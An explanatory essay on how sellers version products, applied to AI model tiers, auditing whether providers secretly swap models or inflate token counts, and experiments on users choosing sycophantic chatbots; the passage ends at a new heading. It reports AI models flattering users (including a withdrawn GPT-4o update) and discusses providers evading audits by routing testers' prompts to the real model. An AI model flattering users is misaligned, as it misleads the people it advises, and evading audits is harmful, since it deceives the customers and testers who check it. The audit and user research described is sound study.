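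Intel did something similar with its 486SX processor. The full version, the 486DX, included a maths coprocessor, which speeds up calculations with decimals. Early 486SX chips contained the coprocessor too, but Intel had disabled it. In 1991 the 486DX sold for $588 and the 486SX for $333. Customers who later needed the coprocessor could buy an upgrade chip, the 487SX, a complete 486DX that took over from the original processor. Intel eventually made the 486SX without a coprocessor. That chip needed less silicon, so its lower price may then have partly reflected a lower production cost.

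Software companies can degrade a product without adding hardware. In the 1990s Microsoft sold Windows NT Workstation for about $260 and Windows NT Server for at least $730. According to Varian, an analysis by the publisher O'Reilly found that they were essentially the same operating system, although Workstation could serve far fewer users at once. Software also lets a company add or remove restrictions after the sale. Tesla sold two versions of a car with the same battery and used software to limit the cheaper one to 60 of its 75 kilowatt-hours. In 2017 it lifted the limit remotely for owners fleeing a hurricane in Florida.

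Varian recommends this kind of versioning. An extra copy of an information product costs almost nothing, so the seller should base prices on what the product is worth to each group of customers rather than on cost. It should design the best version first, then make the cheaper ones by removing whatever the highest-paying customers value most. Varian's examples include delayed stock prices, low-resolution images and slower software. The seller must also ensure that customers can't easily undo the damage. Varian suggests three versions if the seller doesn't know how many to offer, because many buyers avoid the cheapest and the most expensive options.

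### Why buyers object

On this reasoning, a customer should care about the cheap version's features and price, not how the company made it. *Consumer Response to Versioning* (Gershoff, Kivetz and Keinan, 2011) tested this in six studies of electronic products.

In the first, 76 people chose between printers from two rival brands, both of which printed 15 pages a minute. One brand also sold a faster model. Some participants read that this brand made its fast printer by adding a chip to the slow one, and others read that it made the slow printer by adding a chip to the fast one. A third group was told nothing about the method. People who read that the brand slowed its printer down rated the method 4.7 out of 7 for unfairness, while the other groups rated it 3.4 and 3.3. They also leaned towards the rival brand, averaging 9.2 on a 13-point scale where higher numbers favoured the rival, compared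 with 5.1 in both other groups.

The other studies looked for circumstances that make people more or less tolerant of a degraded product. The table gives the average unfairness score for each, again out of 7.

| People | Degraded product | Less tolerated | More tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | Phone with features disabled by software | No mention of whether this is common: 5.0 | Described as common in the industry: 4.1 |
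| 90 | Music player with half its memory removed | Same colour as the better model: 5.8 | Different colour: 4.9 |
| 84 | Music player with half its memory cut off | Disconnected chip left inside: 4.7 | Chip removed and destroyed: 3.7 |
| 203 | Slowed-down printer | Sold beside the faster model: 5.4 | Sold in a different shop: 4.3 |
| 77 | DVD player with a worse video chip | Chip swapped at the last step: 5.2 | Chip swapped at an early step: 4.5 |

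Gershoff and colleagues explain these results in two ways. People assume that a company spends more to make a better product, and they resent a company that spends extra to make a worse one. They also compare the cheap version with the full one, and the more alike the two are, the more the company seems to have taken something away. Dislike of waste can't be the main reason, because people thought it fairer to destroy a working chip than to leave it in place.

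These were small studies of imaginary purchases, with many student participants, and the researchers told participants exactly what the company had done. The studies therefore measure how people react when they find out, but not how often they would find out. Real customers sued Verizon after it disabled some of the Bluetooth functions of a Motorola phone, and according to Gershoff and colleagues, it eventually paid more than $10 million to settle the class action.

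An AI provider that expects the same reaction has a reason to make its cheap variant a separate, smaller model with its own name. In the phone study, people who read that the two phones simply ran different software rated the method only 3.2. A full-sized model instructed to perform badly would be more like the music player with the disconnected chip, and a provider that used one would have a strong reason to hide it.

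### What separates ChatGPT's plans

In August 2026 OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chats, a new default model called GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button for harder questions. Limits remained on file uploads, images and other tools. Plus and Pro subscribers got an improved version of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for the amount of reasoning behind each answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that GPT-6 versions of Luna and Sol replaced these models in October, with the same division between plans.

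The table lists some of the main differences between cheaper and more expensive plans. Go costs $8 a month, Plus costs $20, and the three Pro plans cost $100, $200 and $500.

| Difference | Cheaper plans | More expensive plans | Could running costs explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model (October 2026) | Free, Go: GPT-6 Luna | Plus and above: GPT-6 Sol | Probably |
| Voice model (September 2026) | Go: 3 hours a day with a mini model | Plus: 3 hours a day with the full model | Probably |
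| Tokens the model can consider at once (early 2026) | Free: 16,000; Go and Plus: 32,000 | Pro: 128,000 | Partly |
| Image generation (mid-2026) | Free: limited and slower | Plus and Pro: more images | Partly |
| "Ultrafast" speed (October 2026) | Pro at $100 or $200: not available | Pro at $500: available | Not on its own |

Luna is probably cheaper to run than Sol. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT*, describes it as the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, and smaller models need less computing for each token. Luna also seems only modestly less accurate than Sol. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave 62% fewer answers with a factual error than the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol gave 68% fewer. So for every 100 faulty answers from the older model, Luna would give 38 and Sol 32.

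Cost is a weaker explanation for why people on the Go plan couldn't use Sol at all. OpenAI gave them Luna even when they asked for deeper reasoning. It could have let them trade some of their allowance for a few answers from Sol, as Plus users can for its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. A Plus user could send 5 to 45 messages to Astra in five hours, or 10 to 100 to Sol, according to Pixel Magazine's *OpenAI liga o GPT-6 Astra aos planos topo, mas corta nas mensagens* (2026), which infers that Astra is expensive to run. A smaller allowance limits the cost and still lets users choose the model. Keeping Sol off the Go plan looks more like screening, though OpenAI may simply have wanted Go to be easy to understand.

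In September OpenAI (2026) replaced the full voice model on Go with a mini version but allowed up to three hours a day, the same as on Plus, so the two plans differ in the quality of voice conversations rather than their length. The August change for free users also removed a limit on quantity and left the difference in model quality. Both changes fit the earlier point that quantity limits do little to steer professionals, but falling costs or the wish to show more ads to people who chat for longer could also explain them.

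Limits on how much text a model can consider are harder to judge. The figures in the table come from the software developer Simon Willison, who noticed that they were all far below the 400,000 tokens OpenAI listed for the underlying model, GPT-5.2. Long documents take more computing to read, but an overall token budget would also control that use, and it would let a free user submit one long contract a month. A low limit on every conversation is close to the ideal damage described earlier, whether or not OpenAI chose it for that reason.

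Slowness can also have an innocent cause. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* offered free users "limited and slower image generation", while OpenAI promises Plus subscribers faster responses and priority at busy times. Making free requests wait for idle machines saves money, because OpenAI then needs fewer machines. Delaying requests when machines are already idle saves nothing, as when FedEx held second-day packages in Los Angeles. Both delays look the same to a user, but measuring them at quiet times of day would help to distinguish them, because a queue should then disappear.

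Ultrafast, a speed setting for Astra and one other model, is the hardest case to explain by running costs. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* states that Ultrafast uses up a plan's allowance at eight times the normal rate. Subscribers on the $500 plan who run out can buy credits to keep using it, at six times the normal credit rate. Subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans can also buy credits, but not for Ultrafast. If the credit rate covers the cost of serving $500 subscribers, it should cover the cost of serving the others too. OpenAI may have too few fast machines to offer the setting more widely, and the restriction applied "at launch", so it could be temporary. Otherwise, the most natural explanation is that OpenAI wants heavy users to move to the $500 plan.

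The launch of that plan also shows how hard it is to infer a company's intent. On the same day, September 29, OpenAI announced that it would reduce the usage included in the $200 plan and keep the price the same. Screening theory predicts that a seller adding a more expensive plan will make the next one down less attractive. OpenAI attributed the reduction to its "increasingly efficient models". A month later it cancelled the reduction and doubled the Work and Codex allowances of the $100 and $500 plans. The quick reversal suggests that OpenAI had not found the ideal amount by which to degrade the $200 plan, although customers' complaints or a rival's offer could have changed what was ideal.

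Some evidence points against deliberate degradation. OpenAI gives everyone many features that cost little to run, including locked chats, flashcards and connections to Apple's calendar. It reserved its "dots", agents that work continuously on their own cloud computers, for the Pro plans and certain business plans. A provider that used features only to separate customers would also hold back some of the cheap ones. OpenAI has made exceptions, such as a tool that suggests a programmer's next message, which only Pro subscribers could use during its trial.

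These restrictions all affect capability, speed or quantity, and OpenAI announces most of them. They therefore differ from a hidden change in how frankly a model answers.

### When a provider can check who is asking

Providers offer some variants only to approved customers. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, requires "trusted-access approval". 9to5Mac reports that Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety rules, and that OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying users generally.

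Vetting is a substitute for screening, because a provider that checks identities can refuse the cheap option to people who could pay more. For example, OpenAI offers approved laboratories at American universities up to 30 free business accounts for up to a year, with access to GPT-Rosalind subject to separate approval. A drug company that would pay a great deal can't get the free accounts by claiming to be a university, so OpenAI doesn't need to make them worse than the accounts it sells.

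The same applies to permissiveness. A general model may refuse a question about a dangerous virus because the provider can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone with bad intentions. The refusal makes the model less useful to the researcher, but its purpose is to keep the information from dangerous users, not to raise the price of another variant. Once the provider can verify the researcher, it can offer them a more permissive model and leave the general one unchanged.

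Vetting may exclude researchers outside the approved institutions who have the same needs but no way to prove who they are. Verification also removes the need for screening only to the extent that it reveals what the seller wants to know. Two approved laboratories may value the same model very differently, so a provider that charged them could still have a reason to offer them a menu.

### Testing whether a provider has switched models

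IBM's customers could open the printer and inspect it, but users of an AI service see only text, so an outsider has to infer which model produced it. The usual method is to send the same prompts many times to both the service and a trusted copy of the advertised model, then compare the two sets of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure of distance between the collections. Let a and a′ be two answers from the service, b and b′ two answers from the trusted copy, and k a score for how similar two texts are. The distance is

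D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

If both collections come from the same model, two answers from different collections are as similar on average as two from the same collection, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate D. If the real D is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, they conclude that the service is not running the advertised model in its original form.

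With about ten answers per prompt, the researchers' best test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. They checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models in the summer of 2024, and in 11 of them the answers differed from those of the model Meta had released. This doesn't prove cheating, because a company may have compressed the model to save money, used different settings or made a mistake in its software.

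*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such tests work against a provider trying to avoid detection. Text-only tests struggled to detect slightly compressed models and providers that replaced the model for only some requests. The formula for D shows why partial replacement is hard to detect. If a provider sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, D falls to a hundredth of its value under full replacement, and a tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to notice. A provider could also recognise a tester's prompts and send only those to the real model.

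*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last problem. The tester sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the service only once, so the service never receives the suspicious series of repeated prompts. The tester then scores the answer and ranks it among many answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

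A stronger test compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token, because these rarely match closely between two different models. But many providers don't reveal these probabilities. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that can certify which model it is running, though this would require the provider's cooperation.

All these methods need a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders have one for Llama, because Meta publishes it, but only OpenAI has copies of Luna and Sol. A tester can still look for unannounced changes by comparing ChatGPT's answers today with answers saved last month, or with answers from the same model sold to developers. This comparison can't show that either version is the model OpenAI could have supplied, and it is irrelevant to a variant that the company openly describes as smaller.

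### Auditing the bill

Developers who pay by the token face a related problem, because they can't easily check how many tokens a model used. The same word can often be written as one token or as several, so a dishonest provider could report extra tokens without changing the text the developer sees. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a test that accumulates evidence across answers. In the researchers' experiments, it detected a dishonest provider after fewer than about 70 answers, with a less than 5% chance of accusing an honest one.

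Reasoning models are harder to audit because providers also charge for tokens the customer never sees. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the provider publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden text, so an auditor can check random pieces without reading all of it. The auditor also checks whether those pieces are relevant to the answer, in case the provider padded the text with nonsense. The method caught up to about 95% of inflated counts, but again it works only if the provider takes part.

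Even when a provider bills accurately, the model may do too much thinking or too little. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compare charging per token with charging a fixed price per request. They measured five models on 106 programming tasks. For the three models with published prices, the bill under token pricing always grew faster than the cost of computing as the model made more attempts at a task. A provider paid per token may therefore profit from extra attempts even when they hardly improve the answer. Under a fixed price, most of the arrangements they consider give the provider a reason to make fewer attempts, or at least no reason to make more.

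Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the user. Suppose it costs 10 cents in computing and 5 cents' worth of waiting, and raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points without making a wrong answer more likely. It is then worthwhile for anyone who values a correct answer at more than $3 (0.15/0.05). A provider that charges a fixed price may skip it for everybody. So a thin answer on a monthly subscription may come from the provider's wish to save on computing, which it would have even if it sold only one plan.

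### Accidents that look like degradation

In August 2025 many users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had got worse, and some suspected the company of cutting costs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blamed three overlapping bugs and denied that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user with one misrouted request was likely to have later ones misrouted too, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing.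 The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could remove the most likely next word from a model's options.

An outside test could easily have missed the first fault in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 100 independent requests has only a 55% chance of including even one of them, and one slightly worse answer would not prove there was a fault. Anthropic's own tests also failed to catch the problems.

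Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the cause, but the pattern of faults supports it. The second fault affected Opus 4.1, then the company's most expensive model, and a seller that degrades a product to steer customers towards a better one would leave its best product alone.

A provider can also make a model's alignment worse by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Both free and paying users received the update, so it could not have helped sell one plan over another.

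Even careful training may fail to make a model frank in every situation. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that learned to correct people's arithmetic might still praise their bad business plans. If a company trains two variants separately, they could end up frank in different situations, even if the company wanted both to be equally frank.

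### Is there evidence of intent?

There is no documented case of an AI provider making one variant's alignment worse to sell another. The known differences between plans are mostly in capability, speed and quantity, and the known alignment failures have other plausible explanations.

In its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI listed readiness to correct users among the improvements to Sol, the model for paying subscribers, but not among those to Luna. This is the closest thing to a suspicious difference, but the announcement devotes far more space to Sol in general, and Luna may have had similar training.

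An outsider could test for a difference by asking both models factual questions in neutral terms, keeping only those that both answer correctly, and then asking these again while confidently asserting a wrong answer. If Luna gave in much more often than Sol, ignorance of the facts could not be the reason. Running cost would also be a weak explanation, since disagreeing with a user takes about as much computing as agreeing. However, small models may be easier to sway. Repeating the test on large and small models that a company publishes openly, and so has no reason to make one worse to sell the other, would show how much of the gap comes from size.

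Even a gap between variants that model size couldn't explain might be an accident of training. Training on users' ratings can make a model both more helpful and more flattering, whereas IBM's extra chips had no use except to slow the printer down. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence from inside the company, such as instructions for the cheap variant to flatter users, or a decision not to fix a known fault because it helped sell subscriptions.

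## Do people choose the AI variant that serves them best?

Even if a provider degrades nothing, users may choose a variant that serves them badly. Some may not know which variant performs better, and published test results would help them. Others may knowingly give up some performance for something they care about more, such as staying in control, and they may not need help. Others may like a variant now that harms them later. For example, users who enjoy flattery may keep choosing a flattering variant even when they know that a franker one gives better advice.

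Several recent experiments let people choose among AI systems or compared people's ratings of them. Nearly all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and participants usually tried a system for only a few minutes before judging it.

### Picking the more accurate agent

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people know which AI agent will decide as they would. They asked 267 Americans to choose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an agent that would choose gambles for them. Each person then picked one of two agents, which ran on the same model. One would see the person's 13 choices and the other would see only the instructions. The chosen agent's decisions could determine the person's bonus. Everyone later chose one gamble from each of 13 new pairs, and the researchers counted how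 many of these choices each agent predicted correctly.

The agent that saw past choices was right 74% of the time, the one that saw instructions 71%, and one with no information about the person 65%. Excluding ties, 56% of people had picked the agent that did better for them, which is not significantly more than chance.

These people didn't know which agent performed better. They were trying to pick the more accurate one, since 82% chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who picked the agent with their instructions typically thought it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate for them. Nobody saw an agent's predictions before choosing, so they had no chance to discover this.

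Luck probably makes people look worse at choosing than they are. The two agents disagreed on only about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three of the 13. If one agent would be right in 60% of disagreements in the long run, it would come out ahead over three disagreements only 65% of the time. Someone who knew for certain which agent was better would appear to have chosen wrongly the other 35% of the time. Also, fewer than 200 people were left after removing ties, so the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 63%.

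Part of the difficulty is that people describe their own preferences poorly. An agent was right 73% of the time when it followed instructions that an AI model had written after seeing a person's 13 choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a similar gap in the PRISM data, where 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI answer mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. People's relative priorities did not predict which concrete features they rated more highly.

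Changes of mind probably don't explain this. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants two years later, and 92% agreed that their original description still reflected what they wanted from an AI. So a user can have a stable idea of what they want and still not know which variant on a menu provides it.

People can even lose track of which answer they preferred. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people pick the better answer from pairs of AI answers and explain each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as if they had picked it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. After one swap, a person who had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus gave Lucifer the name "morning star" praised the other answer for its accuracy.

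Wu's experiment suggests that many choices between single answers reflect weak preferences, so a user who tries each variant once may not learn much about which is better. It doesn't show that people's original choices were wrong, because the answers were on unfamiliar subjects and the explanation page showed only one of them, without a label.

Differences between variants may become clearer with use. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users. Some users had detected flattery by asking other chatbots the same question, proposing deliberately bad business ideas, or pretending to be someone else. But people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so their posts provide little evidence of how many users never do.

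### Keeping control

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. They traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player, and could use a different kind of AI help in each of three games. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plans, and a delegate made moves without asking. The same AI model powered all three. The researchers measured how much of the largest possible gain from trade each group achieved. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54%.

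| Kind of help | Players who would prefer it in future | Change in the group's gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |
| None of them | 21% | |

Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.033), and that was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The adviser could have helped more, but players often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to the cautious trades that people make unaided.

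Many who preferred the adviser thought it was effective, but some also liked keeping the final say, so they valued something besides performance. One wrote, "I still have full control." However, the instructions deliberately left out that the AI played better than most people, so some players may not have known how much performance they gave up by keeping control. The game also put the adviser at a disadvantage, because players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the AI took about ten seconds of that to respond, which left less time to consider its suggestion.

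The best choice for the group may not have been best for each player. Even the deals that people proposed themselves created more value in games with a delegate than in games without one. A player who kept control could therefore benefit when others delegated.

How much control people want depends on what the AI will do for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them how three AI advisers responded to everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For someone who cares more about friends than achievement, one adviser recommended the party for the friend's sake, and another recommended it because going would help the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, because a friendship lasts longer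 if you don't overextend yourself.

When people picked an adviser to consult about a similar decision, they most often chose the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision (40%). Another 31% chose the adviser that shared both their values and their decision, and 29% chose the one that shared only their decision. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always want agreement. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some people may have agreed with the adviser classified as opposing them.

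The preference for an opposing adviser disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks. People also rejected all three advisers more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of the time for a consultation to 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so these choices can't come from misjudging the advisers' performance. People seem to have wanted a different perspective when asking for advice, and control when the AI would act. Using one variant for everything may therefore serve a user well in one role and badly in another.

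### Choosing a sycophantic variant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 54.6% of 500 people chose a sycophantic system over a neutral and a challenging one. Each person described a personal situation and discussed it with all three unlabelled systems, sending three messages to each. Those who chose the sycophantic system were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging system more often said that its advice was objective.

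So most of these people don't seem to have mistaken flattery for better advice. They valued feeling understood, which is separate from performance. They may also have had to accept flattery to get warmth. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still criticise, but none of the three systems was designed to do both. The researchers used a second processing step to remove validating language from the neutral system's answers. If the menu had included a warm but frank variant, fewer people might have chosen the sycophantic one.

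Other evidence suggests people do not want ever more flattery. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave about 1,500 people ten tasks each, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before most tasks, participants talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. They then said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that their answer might determine which one they got later. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though this last result was only marginally significant.

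The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported whatever the person was leaning towards, compared with 77% for their more sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared a flattering chatbot with one that hardly flattered at all. People may like about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots now provide. The subject may matter too, because someone may want support when a relationship is in trouble but plain information about an investment.

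Kirk and colleagues compared how much sycophancy and other qualities appeal to users. Each participant talked to four unlabelled models side by side, all based on Meta's Llama. One was the original model, and the researchers gave another a written description of the user. They had trained the third on everyone's earlier ratings and the fourth on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual.

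| Model | Chosen after one answer | Weekly price people said they would pay, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 29% | +$0.33 |
| Trained and adjusted to the individual | 32% | +$0.43 |
| Given a written description of the user | 18% | −$0.22 |

The trained models were also more sycophantic, by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. But sycophancy accounts for only about one point of the trained models' advantage of roughly seven points out of 100, while more specific answers account for about two. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer also went with 57% higher odds that people would choose it. Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether the longer or more flattering answers served people better, so their results don't show whether people chose badly.

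### What sycophancy does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people liked flattering advice that may have harmed their relationships. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read an AI answer that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. In both experiments, people who received sycophantic answers rated them about 9% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of using the system again 13% higher. They were also surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, willingness to make amends was 10% lower with the sycophantic chatbot.

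That comparison may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. The researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and people might have liked a neutral chatbot just as much as the sycophantic one. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic with neutral conversations about conflicts. The sycophantic system did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. It is also unclear whether the people in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment should have apologised, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes.

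Some users may not recognise flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people described a sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as a non-sycophantic one. Someone who enjoys a sycophantic chatbot may therefore misjudge how good its advice is.

Detecting harm that builds up over time requires a longer study. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging system, or to no AI. Those with a system had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

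By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic system were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral system. This effect is small. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people or in their emotional well-being. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Of the study's four main measures, only the one comparing AI with friends and family as a source of advice showed a clear difference.

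This is still the best evidence that people may like a variant that later harms them, since the system most people chose in one experiment slightly reduced satisfaction in another. But the experiments involved different people, and the three-week study assigned systems at random, so it can't show whether sycophancy has the same effect on those who would choose it. The researchers checked whether people with weaker social ties suffered more and found no sign of this.

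Flattery can also harm users by crowding out useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way each person was leaning before the conversation. The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although 82% of the experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect in either direction, so its users missed out on this moderating influence. People also liked it less, so in this case they preferred the chatbot that served them better.

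### What is in a user's interest?

Whether any of these choices were mistakes depends on what counts as a user's interest. Suppose an AI delegate would earn someone $5 a month more than an adviser would, but they would pay $8 a month to keep control. The adviser is then the better choice for them, even though it earns them less. If they would pay only $2 for control and chose the adviser because they didn't know about the extra $5, they made a mistake. An experiment that measures only earnings can't distinguish between these cases.

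Feeling understood may also be worth paying for. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness often sought affirming answers as emotional support. The researchers argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Other users in the discussions worried that isolated people were becoming dependent on that affirmation.

Ibrahim and colleagues take a less favourable view. Feeling understood by other people usually has wider benefits, such as making us more willing to admit that we might be wrong, but feeling understood by the sycophantic system brought no such benefit in their study. They conclude that letting users choose a style is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will mostly have to make the models less sycophantic. Their evidence supports this only if the harm outweighs the comfort of feeling understood. The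 harm they measured was small, and they did not measure how much the comfort was worth to users.

Researchers who want to defer to users' preferences must decide how to measure them. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the model people rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for in 72% of cases. Their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first or how much they wrote, only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. The model that gets the most messages is therefore often not the one its users would call the best.

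### How to tell the explanations apart

A more decisive experiment would let people choose a variant and then give some of them a different one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses this design. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another person, and the researchers gave some of them their choice and others the alternative. AI support was better only when people had chosen it, which an experiment that ignored their choices would have missed.

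To test a menu of variants, researchers could have people use several for a few weeks, in their own work and private lives, and then choose one and pay for it. Half would get the variant they chose and half a different one. Comparing people who made the same choice would show how a variant affects the people who want it. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction, the researchers would need about 780 people who made the same choice, with 390 in each half. If 55% of participants chose the sycophantic variant, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,400 people.

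To tell whether people choose the variant that serves them best, researchers would need to measure results as well as approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* measures both for four versions of an assistant, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. In one study, people discuss political questions with the assistant, and the researchers track their opinions and confidence. In another, people get feedback on their writing, and the researchers measure the quality of the final text. But the researchers assign the versions at random, so the design doesn't show who would choose a sycophantic version or how it would affect those people.

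At the end, the researchers could tell participants how others who made the same choice fared with each variant, and then let them choose again.

| Results with the chosen variant | Choice after seeing the results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse from the start | Switch | They did not know which variant performed better |
| Worse from the start | Stay | They value something else more than performance |
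| Better at first, worse later | Switch | They liked a variant that harmed them later |

Someone who stays with a variant after learning that it makes people like them lonelier would be harder to classify. They may value the comfort it gives them more than other people's company, or they may have come to depend on it. Asking them again after a few weeks without the variant would help distinguish the two, because only dependence should fade in that time.

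## How do people use the model menus they already have?

ChatGPT's users choose model variants for their own work and private lives, unlike most participants in experiments. OpenAI has published only a few figures on what people picked, but it has redesigned the menu several times since 2025, and those changes help explain users' choices.

### A list that few people used

In the summer of 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber could choose among GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini. The names were little help in choosing. GPT-4o was the everyday model, and GPT-4.1 was especially good at coding. The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, worked through a problem at length before answering, so they did better on hard questions but took longer.

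On August 7 OpenAI replaced the list with GPT-5. According to Fortune (2025), the name covered at least five variants, and a program called a router chose which one answered each prompt, switching to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as a fix for a confusing menu. Paying users could still select the reasoning version themselves.

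Three days later, Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Fast Company (2025) concluded that many people weren't using AI to its fullest. But a daily share doesn't show how many people had never tried a reasoning model. If every Plus subscriber had used one once a fortnight, the daily share would also have been about 7%. The later figures seem to include people whom the router sent to a reasoning model, so they don't measure choice. They also cover only the first three days, when many people were trying something new.

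Still, on a given day, few people chose reasoning when they had to select it themselves. Some may not have known that o3 was better at hard questions. Others may have known but not wanted to wait, or may have asked questions that GPT-4o answered just as well.

Some users disliked waiting. In September 2025, after complaints about slow answers, OpenAI let paying users set how long GPT-5 reasoned. It also changed the default for Plus subscribers from Extended to a shorter setting, Standard. In January 2026 it shortened Standard further because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses".

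The Decoder article *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people wrongly expect faster answers to be better. But someone converting cups to grams has good reason not to wait. Still, users notice every delay but notice a wrong answer only if they check it, so a preference for speed may reflect perceived value more than true value.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by sometimes showing people a reasoning model's answer beside the fast model's, with no extra wait. People who saw no improvement would have been right to be indifferent. Those who preferred the reasoning model's answer and began choosing that model probably hadn't known how good it was. If people preferred its answer but still chose the fast model, the wait was probably the reason.

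### The return of GPT-4o

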